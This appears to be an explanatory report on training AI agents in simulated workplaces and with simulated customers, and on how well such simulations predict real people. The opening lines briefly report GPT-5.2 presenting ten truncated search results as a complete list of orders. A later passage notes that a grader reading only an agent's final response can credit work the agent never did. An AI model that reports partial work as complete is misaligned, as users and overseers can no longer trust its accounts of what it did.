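The records contain deliberate flaws, such as conflicting dates and missing details. One search tool returns at most ten results and gives no sign when there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, it got ten, the earliest from 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

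Finally, experts wrote the tasks and the criteria for grading the agent's responses. One criterion requires the agent to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. A language model checks the agent's final response against each criterion. Mehta and colleagues expect narrow, factual criteria to make these grades reliable, but they don't report how often the grades match a person's.

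An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. During training, though, it gets partial credit:

reward = criteria met ÷ total criteria

Suppose a task has ten criteria, and a model makes sixteen attempts that each meet between five and nine of them. All sixteen fail, so the model would learn nothing from them if only a pass earned a reward. With partial credit, training can still favour the attempts that met the most criteria.

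### What an agent learned at Corecraft

Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model went through 1,000 tasks once, making 16 attempts at each. They then tested it on 150 Corecraft tasks it hadn't seen and on several tests from other groups. BFCL Parallel checks whether a model can correctly issue several commands to software tools at once. τ²-Bench Retail tests customer service in a different invented shop, where a language model plays the customers. Tool Decathlon, which Qwen-AgentWorld's developers also used, has 108 tasks in working software.

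| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Level of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.39 | Unseen tasks in the same simulator |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 | Other artificial tests |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 | Other artificial tests |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 | Real software |

The gain was largest on unseen Corecraft tasks, where the trained agent completed about 17 more out of 150, but those tasks use the same shop, tools and style of grading as the training tasks. τ²-Bench Retail is also fairly similar to the training tasks, because it involves looking up orders and applying a shop's rules.

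The Tool Decathlon result is more impressive because the benchmark includes tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, that have little to do with selling PC parts. After training, the model passed about 28 tasks, up from 20, and the number it solved in all three test runs rose from 10 to 19. It also took an average of 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough work. If so, part of the gain may come from a general habit of persistence, which the model could learn from many other kinds of practice.

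They also report that the gains on Tool Decathlon were broadest in tasks structured like Corecraft's, such as those that require retrieving data in several steps. Their breakdown by category gives only the model's scores after training, so readers can't check where it improved.

Corecraft scores are a poor guide to how models rank in other software. On Tool Decathlon, the trained model scored between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. Yet Haiku had passed only 7 per cent of the unseen Corecraft tasks, about a fifth of the trained model's rate.

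### The missing comparison

Mehta and colleagues believe that realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert-written criteria helped the training carry over. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they compared the trained model only with the same model before training. GLM 4.6 might have improved just as much after the same amount of reinforcement learning on plainer tasks. Testing the explanation would require training copies of the model in degraded versions of Corecraft, with model-generated tasks, simpler criteria or less complex records, and they leave this to future work.

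The Corecraft experiment also didn't include a copy of the model trained on a real shop's support work. The transfer effectiveness ratio requires a group that learns from real practice alone, so nobody can calculate it for Corecraft. The results show that practice in Corecraft was useful, but not how many real support tickets it could replace.

### Workplaces written by a language model

Hiring experts to write every task is expensive, so other groups have tried to do without the experts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lü, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthAgent, a system in which language models invent the job, the software, the customer and the grading criteria.

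SynthAgent starts with a short description of a person, such as an engineer who looks after databases, taken from a large collection based on web text. Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, works out how that person would do some task and invents suitable tools. It adds prohibitions, such as not restarting a particular database at a busy time. It then rewrites the task as a vague request and moves the missing details into a private note for the simulated user. The simulated user might tell the agent only that a checkout page keeps failing, and the agent would have to ask to learn that someone had just installed a new version of the software.

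A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, makes up the tools' responses, so nobody has to build the tools. It also plays the user. To keep the model consistent, the system stores every earlier tool request and response for a task and shows them to the model each time. If an agent reads the same log file in two attempts at the task, it should find the same error both times. The store holds only about 30 entries per task on average.

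The grading criteria come from four attempts by Qwen3-235B at each task. A model extracts the steps that mattered and the questions that the agent should have asked. The system discards tasks in which the stronger model left too much of the planned work undone. The reward is then:

reward = 0, if the agent does something prohibited

reward = (share of steps completed + share of required questions asked) ÷ 2, otherwise

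In one task, the agent produces a newsletter for an elderly person, using a voice message that must last no more than 90 seconds. The task has seven steps and five required questions. An agent that completes six steps and asks three questions scores (0.86 + 0.60) ÷ 2, or 0.73. An agent that transcribes the message without checking its length scores zero, however good the newsletter is.

Lü and colleagues generated 15,096 tasks this way, using about 25,000 tokens for each. That is roughly 380 million tokens, or about $380 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. Experts could write very few tasks for that money. But nobody who does these jobs checked the results, so the agent learns Qwen3-235B's standard of good work.

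Large developers seem to rely on similar material. According to Lü and colleagues, technical reports on models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show that synthetic data is central to reinforcement learning for agents. They add that the developers do not release this data or describe in detail how they make it.

### Separating workplace practice from other training

Lü and colleagues tested their agents on 14 sets of tasks, seven of which involve customer service or calling software tools. Training raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on these seven from about 24 per cent to 42.9 per cent. A Qwen3 model four times its size scored 36.0 per cent without this training. The airline, shop and telephone company in these tests are invented, and a language model plays their customers, so the tests belong with the other artificial ones, although Lü and colleagues call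 them "real-world". A different model played the customers in training, so the agent couldn't succeed merely by learning one model's habits.

The remaining seven sets contain mathematics and web search problems. The search tests use live Google results, which places them at the level of real software. But the training also included about 4,000 mathematics and search problems that a model had rewritten from an existing dataset, so the gains on these tests can't be credited to the invented workplaces. The paper's description of the agents as trained entirely on synthetic data is also an exaggeration.

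Those extra problems allowed a useful comparison, because Lü and colleagues trained one copy of the model on them alone, with no workplace practice. For another copy, they kept the workplace tasks but gave the agent the full instructions, so it didn't need to question a user.

| Training | Average over three customer service tests | Average over four tool-calling tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 28.1% |
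| Mathematics and search problems only | 28.8% | 37.9% |
| Workplace tasks with full instructions added | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| Workplace tasks with missing details added | 43.3% | 42.6% |

Practice at mathematics and search raised the customer service average by 10 points. That is more than Corecraft's 7.4-point gain on τ²-Bench Retail, although the models started from different levels and the tests don't match exactly. The same kind of practice accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement on the tool-calling tests. An agent can therefore get better at office tasks without training on office work, so Corecraft's lack of a control is a serious weakness.

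The comparison also shows that invented workplaces can contribute something of their own. Tasks that withheld details from the agent added nearly 15 points in customer service, while the same kind of task with complete instructions added nothing. One reason is that an agent with a full list of steps tends to do the same thing every time, so its attempts earn similar scores. An agent that has to decide what to ask chooses well on some attempts and badly on others, so its scores vary and it can learn from the differences.

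This benefit doesn't require a very realistic workplace. Real customers leave things out, and a crude simulation can reproduce that, much as a plywood cockpit was enough to teach pilots a procedure. But the simulated customers in the tests also have information that the agent must ask for, so the tests favour the skill SynthAgent trains. Real customers may leave out other things, or answer a different question from the one the agent asked.

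Training on more tasks helped, but the gains shrank. With 5,000 workplace tasks, the customer service average was 37.9 per cent, and tripling the number of tasks added 5.4 points. Practising the tasks also worked better than imitating Qwen3-235B's solutions, which gave an average of 34.4 per cent with the full set.

### How much the simulator's own ability matters

Lü and colleagues tested whether a stronger language model provides better training when it invents the workplace's responses. They replaced the 30-billion-parameter simulator with the 235-billion-parameter one and trained on 5,000 tasks.

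| Test | Agent trained with the smaller simulator | Agent trained with the larger simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 26.0% | 25.5% |
| Telephone company | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Shop | 52.2% | 52.0% |

The larger simulator made no difference. Lü and colleagues conclude that making up tool responses mostly requires filling in the right format and recognising repeated requests, which a small model does well enough.

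In the Qwen-AgentWorld experiments, by contrast, a specially trained simulator gave much better practice than an ordinary Qwen model. The results may differ because SynthAgent's tools exist only in its simulation, so any plausible and consistent response is correct, whereas a simulator of existing software has to reproduce that software's behaviour accurately.

Both of SynthAgent's simulators also belong to the same model family, and the larger one wrote the tasks in both cases. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a weaker or very different model wrote them. The choice of task writer could matter more than the choice of simulator, because the task determines what the work consists of and what counts as doing it well. A model with little knowledge of insurance fraud would write easy fraud cases, even if another model simulated the claimant well.

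### Thousands of companies with working databases

AgentMercury (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) combines the low cost of generated workplaces with the consistency of coded ones. It turns a short business scenario into a working company. It first defines what the company does, then the software services it uses, the tables each service needs and the records those tables hold at the start. It generates tasks only after this, so one company can support many of them.

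The last part of each company is a set of rules that connect its services. For example, an insurer might require every approved claim to have a matching entry in the payments system. The software doesn't create the entry or stop the agent from forgetting it, and the agent may have to find the rule in the company's documents. After the agent finishes, a program checks the databases. Corecraft's grader instead reads the agent's final response, which may describe work the agent never did.

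Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 companies in 14 industries and 50 countries. They prepared 43,300 tasks for reinforcement learning, but the results come from a run of 200 training steps that used only 3,200 of them.

Their main business test was EnterpriseOps-Gym, which covers jobs such as email, calendars and personnel administration. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. All of these tests are artificial and come from other groups, so they belong to the second of the five levels.

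| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, average | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| Customer service for an airline | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| Customer service for a shop | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Customer service for a telephone company | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.6 | 44.0 |

Results varied widely across the business areas. The score for work with shared files rose from 6.2 to 15.6, while the score for customer service management fell from 9.2 to 5.6. A larger model, with 35 billion parameters, improved in all eight areas, and its average rose from 24.8 to 28.1. With a different reinforcement learning method, its average reached 28.3, so the benefit doesn't depend on one training method.

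The small model gained three times as many points in competition mathematics as in business tasks. Jeong and Yoon take the gains outside business as a sign that their companies teach general skills. But an invented company's calendar has no obvious connection to number theory, and a simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning improved the way the model works on any subject. For example, responses became much less likely to hit the length limit as training went on. If the untrained model also tended to hit the limit on mathematics problems, learning to finish its answers would raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

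Jeong and Yoon can't rule this out, because they compare each trained model only with its untrained version. Their results fit with SynthAgent's, where practice at mathematics improved performance at customer service. In both, skills seem to carry over between very different tasks, contrary to Reed's expectation that practice at one job helps little with another. But if almost any practice improves almost any score, a gain on a business test is weak evidence that the agent has learned about business.

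Some of the larger model's results look unreliable as well. Before training, it averaged 49.1 on the telephone company test, with a standard deviation of 49.8 over three runs. Those figures are possible only if one run scored close to 0 and another close to 100. The much smaller model scored 92.5 on the same test, so a technical fault is a more likely cause of the near-zero score than a lack of skill. Jeong and Yoon still treat the smaller variation after training as evidence that the agent became more consistent.

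They also trained a model to build new companies from short descriptions. It succeeded with 1 of 30 descriptions before training and 25 afterwards. Success meant passing 12 checks that the company was complete and consistent, for instance that a rule meant to connect two services involved two. None of the checks compared the company with a real one, so an unrealistic company, such as an insurer that paid every claim within an hour, could pass them all.

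### Growing a few dozen tasks into a thousand

Another approach is to have people make a small number of good tasks and let models produce variations. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes turning a few dozen hand-made tasks into more than 1,000 professional environments, or roughly 20 to 40 for each original task.

For each original task, the system looks up related public material, such as computer code, datasets and scientific workflows. One agent, the builder, then changes at least two important features of the task, such as the data, the operations or the required product. The builder also prepares a correct answer and a grading program. A second agent reviews the new task without seeing the builder's reasoning. A third compares it with the original task and rejects it if it has serious defects. Accepted tasks become the starting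 points for the next round.

The developers kept these roles separate because a model that both sets a task and approves the answer could reward its own mistakes. They also produced each correct answer by running the whole procedure on the final data, which proves the task has a solution. The grading program must accept results that match the answer and reject altered ones.

These precautions make the tasks workable, but they don't ensure that the tasks resemble real jobs. The developers claim that later tasks may be closer to professional work than the originals, yet they describe no review by professionals after the first few dozen tasks. The system also relies on more real material than the count of originals suggests, because the public code and datasets contain the work of many more people. Fields that publish little of their work, such as claims handling, would give the system much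 less to build on.

Stronger models then attempted the tasks, and the developers trained Sage-A1.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, to imitate mainly the best attempts. They tested it on 105 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that more than 250 industry experts helped build. The full benchmark has over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields of work done on computers. The agent receives real input data and must produce files using the profession's specialised software. A program compares these files with a hidden correct answer, and only a full score counts as a pass.

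This test is the closest to paid work in any of these experiments. It reaches the level of real software and has some features of the next level, since its tasks follow professional practice. But no professional judges each piece of work, as one does in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and nobody has to use the work afterwards.

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Agents-A1, the laboratory's previous model | 10.2% |
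| Ornith-1.5, another model of the same size | 14.3% |
| Sage-A1.5 | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6% |

Sage-A1.5 passed 20 of the 105 tasks, about nine more than its predecessor and five more than Ornith-1.5. Chance could easily produce a five-task difference between equally good models, and even a nine-task difference is not decisive.

It is also unclear how much the thousand environments contributed, because the developers changed many other things between the two models. They added training in programming, machine learning, scientific problems and long documents, and taught the model to delegate work and check its own progress. Sage-A1.5 did well on the exam's computing and mathematics tasks, passing 26.3 per cent, but the programming training alone could explain that result.

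*Sage-A1.5* gives results before and after training for several of these additions. For example, a version trained specially for machine learning won medals in 72.7 per cent of attempts at past competitions, up from 37.9 per cent. The report gives no such results for the professional environments, and it does not compare the final training with and without them.

The environments also follow the exam's format closely, with professional software, files to deliver and a program that checks the work against a hidden answer. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that kind of test. The developers removed programming and machine learning tasks that overlapped with their tests, but they describe no similar check for the professional environments. A more convincing trial would train two copies of the model, one with the environments and one with the same amount of other practice,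 and have accountants or engineers compare the two copies' work on tasks from a real office.

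## Tests of simulated people against real ones

Language models played most of the customers in the invented companies and in many of the tests that followed, so an agent could pass those tests without dealing with a person. But much professional work depends on how people respond, such as whether a homeowner accepts £9,200 or appeals.

Researchers have to measure separately whether a simulated person accurately predicts what real people would do and whether practicing with it helps an agent deal with real people. A simulator that is right on average can still reward an agent's bad habits, and an agent can learn a useful habit from a crude simulator.

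### How a user simulator is made

Most user simulators are ordinary language models that follow written instructions. For a burst-pipe claim, a developer might start with a persona, such as a retired teacher who writes short messages and hates repeating herself. Her goal is to get £14,000 for her kitchen. The developer then adds hidden facts, such as a damp patch she noticed in March, and rules for what she reveals and how she reacts. For example, she mentions the damp patch only if the agent asks about earlier leaks, and she accepts any offer above £11,000. The agent sees only her messages, so it has to ask about the rest.

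The developer can safely invent the damp patch, because some real homeowners do hide such things. But the £11,000 threshold is a claim about how people weigh money against the trouble of an appeal, and it may be wrong even though the developer wrote it into the instructions.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, created hidden facts by removing details from people's detailed written descriptions of photographs. They split each description into separate details and hid up to 15 of them. A model rewrote the remaining details as a short request for a picture. The simulated user had the full description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered.

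They also gave some simulated users limited patience, using this rule:

chance that the user answers at most b questions = (b ÷ B)^1.5

B is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask. If B is 10, the user answers five or fewer in about 35 per cent of conversations. The researchers chose the exponent by judgement rather than from records of when people stop answering.

### The same agents with real and simulated customers

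Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service test that Corecraft's builders used. τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each person received a customer's instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Thirty-one language models played the same customers with the same agent.

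By the benchmark's own scoring, the agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks when people acted as the customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models in that role, and 77.8 per cent with the easiest one. The simulated customers also wrote differently from people, as these figures for GPT-4o show.

| Share of the customer's messages | Real people | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
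| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task where the agent had the wrong booking, the person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do.

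Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index out of 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate and one covers the customer's ratings of the agent. They score each behaviour as follows:

score = 100 × 2 × smaller rate ÷ (smaller rate + larger rate)

GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness (100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0)). On the whole index, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator could get a perfect score for politeness even if all its customers were equally polite.

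In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. Most groups had about 40 people, who did four tasks each. The agent succeeded in 50 per cent of conversations with the simulated customer and 45.2 per cent of conversations with Americans.

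The gap was much larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent of Americans. Even a perfect simulator would have shown some gap, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs and then used those same results as the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks in the "always fails" group were easier than they looked.

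The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9 per cent of cases and the customer alone in 40.0 per cent. With real customers, they blamed the agent in 24.5 per cent and the customer in 62.2 per cent. Agents that practise only with simulated customers will therefore get too little experience of repairing customers' mistakes.

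However, some of these mistakes may have happened because the participants were playing assigned customers, with conditions such as exchanging a keyboard only for one that is full-size, backlit and has clicky switches. Someone who wanted that keyboard would be less likely to forget a condition. The gap between simulated and genuine customers could therefore be smaller than measured. It could also be larger, because genuine customers can be angrier than paid volunteers.

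Better instructions haven't reliably fixed the simulators. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness, the simulated results moved closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerians.

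### Simulated people as judges

Developers can also have the simulated customer rate the agent afterwards. In the airline and shop tasks, GPT-5.1 and the human customers rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than the customers did, by over half the length of the scale, and gave it a higher overall score. An agent trained on such ratings could learn a manner that people find robotic.

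The results of the program that checks the shop's database also differed from customers' judgements. People considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of conversations that the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it marked as passed. Both can be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the refund went to the wrong card, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

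Simulated users do better at ranking assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing documents. Simulators given a profile of a user's background and writing style produced ratings whose rank correlation with people's ratings was about 0.7, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is good enough to screen out weak assistants, but a developer choosing between two assistants of similar quality would still need ratings from people.

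### Simulators trained on real conversations

Models such as GPT-4o are trained to be helpful assistants, so they are unusually cooperative when they play customers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Microsoft, UserLM-8B, to play the user. They used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o summarised what each person wanted, and UserLM-8B learned to predict the person's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned when to end the conversation.

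UserLM-8B stayed in the role of a user much better than GPT-4o did. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question and the assistant, claiming not to know, asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer, as an assistant would, 61 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for UserLM-8B. A detector of AI-written text rated UserLM-8B's messages as 80 per cent likely to be human on average, compared with 90 per cent for real messages and 3 per cent for GPT-4o's.

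Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and programming tasks to an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people, but no people attempted the tasks. UserLM-8B often added its own requirements, such as a ban on certain Python functions. Real users do that too, but a simulator that did it too often would make an assistant look worse than it is.

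UserLM-8B also did poorly as an airline or shop customer. It scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below many models that were only given written instructions. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. Its training conversations may also have been a poor match for this role, because people ask a chatbot for different things than they ask an airline.

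### Whether the practice helps with real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, directly tested how useful simulated users are for training assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. The first simulator was a model instructed to act as a user. The second began with a real person's opening message, and the third had varied personas. The fourth was trained on WildChat conversations, much as UserLM-8B was. All four simulators used the same underlying model, and the same two judge models graded every conversation.

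They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each. In a separate study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' responses at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | How often people preferred the assistant to its untrained version |
|---|---|---|
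| No training | 51.1% | – |
| Instructions only | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Real opening messages | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Varied personas | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Trained on real conversations | 61.5% | 58.1% |

A preference of 50 per cent means no difference, so practice with the simplest simulator produced no improvement that people could detect. Practice with the simulator trained on real conversations produced a modest but clear improvement. The assistant trained with that simulator also beat the one trained with the simplest simulator 57.3 per cent of the time.

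Using a larger model to simulate the user helped the assistants when the simulator had learned from real conversations, but produced no clear improvement when it was only role-playing. The real data mattered most in creative writing, role-playing and editing. In mathematics and programming, assistants trained with the simplest simulators did about as well as those trained with the best, probably because success there depends little on how the user reacts.

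These results favour building a simulator with real records over building one without them, but only people with access to such records can do this. WildChat exists because many people let researchers publish their chats. No comparable public collection covers homeowners' correspondence with insurers, and Suh and colleagues note that researchers still need to collect such data in more fields.

Simulated users given only instructions can still be useful, as the experiment with hidden picture details shows. Pranav M R and colleagues tested their assistant with 76 people after training it. Each person looked at a photograph, asked for a picture like it, and answered as many questions as they wanted before seeing the result. With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions on average, down from 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures also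 came closer to the photograph, with clarification raising a similarity score by 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant.

The improvement with people was much less dramatic than in simulation, where the trained assistant recovered 78 per cent of the hidden details and the untrained one 28 per cent. But the two measures aren't directly comparable, and the researchers don't know whether people were more satisfied with the pictures. Modelling patience didn't help, since an assistant that had practised with impatient simulated users did no better with other impatient ones than an assistant that had practised with patient ones. The model also didn't account for people stopping sooner when the questions were good, perhaps because they felt they had said enough.

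Simple instructions probably sufficed here because the assistant was learning to ask for missing facts. The right answers were in the description, and the reward didn't depend on anyone's taste or temper. In the writing experiment, the assistant had to please someone whose wishes developed during the conversation. An insurer could use a crude simulated homeowner to teach an agent to ask about earlier leaks, but it would need a much better one to teach the agent to calm an angry homeowner.

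Some results don't fit this division neatly. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes an assistant trained with simulated users on tasks including writing documents. The reward estimated how each response would affect the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. Suh and colleagues class its simulated user with those that rely on instructions alone, so the design of the reward may make up for some lack of realism in the simulated user.

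Small tests with people can also mislead. *UserRL* (2025) reports that agents trained on guessing games did better with five computer science students than with simulated users. The students were told not to reveal the answers but sometimes gave hints anyway.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses the simulator's own assessment of each response as the reward. Assistants trained this way met more of WildBench's checklist items than those trained on an outside judge's scores. Because GPT-5.1 was so generous as a simulated customer, such rewards also need checking against people's ratings.

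### Digital twins of survey respondents

Unlike the simulated users in these experiments, who represent customers in general, a digital twin is meant to represent one particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions each about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. The researchers created each twin by putting a person's answers into a language model's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, asked the twins the same questions, and compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

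The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated twins averaged 0.20 across outcomes, so the twins accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, reached 0.145, so hundreds of further answers added little.

Another measure, accuracy, makes the twins look better than they are. It is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The full twins averaged 0.748 and the demographic ones 0.746, but random answers scored 0.629. An earlier study of twins based on two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers most people give.

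The twins' average answers were only roughly right. They differed from people's averages by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from surveying only about ten people. For a company deciding whether to launch a product, the twins are a weak substitute for a survey of a few hundred customers, though they may be accurate enough to rule out a terrible idea.

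### How an average can hide the errors

Language models learn what people usually say in a given situation. When a model has little information about someone, the safest prediction is close to the typical answer for similar people. Such predictions can match the average well but miss most of the variation. The twins' answers did vary less than real people's.

Suppose 20 per cent of homeowners appeal a certain offer. A simulator that gives every homeowner a 20 per cent chance of appealing predicts the total correctly but can't identify who will appeal. Now suppose a tenth of the homeowners have had a claim refused before, and 65 per cent of them appeal, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 20 per cent, but the simulator underestimates the smaller group's rate by 45 points. An agent that practises with this simulator will rarely meet anyone who reacts as that group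 does.

In the shop tasks, a developer relying on the simulated customer would have missed that the agent succeeded less often with some groups of real people. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate of 50 per cent, but in 39.4 per cent of those with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, although the second group had only 22 people.

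Adding a label to the persona isn't a reliable fix. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers typical names and home cities from India, Kenya and Nigeria. This brought the results about 8 points closer to those of Indian participants, moved them about 9 points further from those of Kenyans, and made almost no difference for Nigerians. A developer could check such changes against records of how people in each group behave, but small groups tend to leave the fewest records.

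With a new product, even the average is uncertain. A model's training data may include thousands of reviews of home insurance, but none of a policy that pays out automatically when a sensor detects water. The model has to extrapolate from similar products, and nobody can tell in advance which similarities customers will care about.

### Simulated shoppers and real A/B tests

Online shops can check predictions about customers with A/B tests, in which two random groups of visitors see different versions of a page and the shop measures which version sells more. *SimGym*, a February 2026 paper from the e-commerce company Shopify, describes using simulated shoppers to predict the results. Shopify models them on a shop's actual customers, has them browse both versions of the live site, and counts how often they add something to the basket. The paper claims that the shoppers can "reliably predict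 A/B test outcomes".

This standard is demanding because it involves real shops and customers spending their own money. A second paper called *SimGym*, published in May 2026, criticises earlier work for not checking simulated shoppers thoroughly against such tests. It points out that an agent can navigate a site sensibly and still fail to predict a change in sales.

Any accuracy figure for simulated shoppers needs to be compared with a baseline. If two-thirds of redesigns reduced sales, someone who always predicted a drop would be right two-thirds of the time without simulating anyone. The method also depends on real data about a shop's visitors, so it is less suited to a shop that hasn't opened. It mostly concerns how existing products are presented, and the effects of presentation are easier to predict than demand for something nobody has sold.

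### Preferences that no market has revealed

Reed argued that no simulator could produce people's responses to a new offer before somebody made it, an idea he traces to Hayek. The digital twins give his argument some support, because they did badly at predicting how individuals would answer new questions. Reed also expected the errors to be unpredictable, and when Peng and colleagues asked experts to forecast how well the twins would do, the experts were generally wrong.

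But the twins did better than chance, which a strict version of Reed's claim would rule out. Some errors also recur across models and tasks. Simulated customers are too polite and cooperative, and the twins were too rational and alike. Developers can measure such errors in familiar situations and try to correct for them in new ones, but attempts to do this with instructions show that correcting one error can easily create another.

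Surveys and role-play also can't settle a question about markets. People who say they would share an article or apply for a job haven't done it, so even a perfect twin would predict only what they say. The shop and airline customers were playing a part and weren't spending their own money. A/B tests record real purchases, but they usually test small changes to a familiar shop.

These studies didn't test several cases that matter for professional work, including negotiation with people who have a lot of their own money at stake, and fraud by people who try to find out what the agent checks and then avoid it. They also didn't test whether customers behave differently once they know an AI handles their claims.

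An insurer could test Reed's claim on a small scale. It would ask simulated homeowners whether they would buy a new kind of policy, record the predicted share of buyers at several prices, and then offer the policy to a random sample of real customers. Accurate predictions for slightly altered versions of old policies would show only that the simulator can make good use of past sales. The results would count against Reed's claim only if the predictions also held for policies unlike any already on the market.

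## Results in deployed work

Simulated customers are useful if agents that practise with them serve real customers better. An insurer could test this by training two copies of a claims agent, only one with simulated practice, then assigning real claims to the two at random and comparing the outcomes.

Three companies have described systems that come close to parts of this test. Google refined a medical chatbot with simulated patients and then tried it with real ones. Salesforce is building simulated workplaces for its business agents. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent in simulation and then on users' reactions. Only Google and Cursor report results from real use, and neither compares an agent that had simulated practice with an otherwise identical one that didn't.

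### A medical chatbot with actors and with patients

AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Google trained an early version partly on simulated consultations. In studies with actors playing patients, AMIE diagnosed about as well as primary care doctors and did better in some respects. An actor's case has a known diagnosis, so AMIE's answers are easy to grade. Real patients are less orderly, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) mentions their anxiety, their varied ways of communicating and the unpredictable forms their illnesses take.

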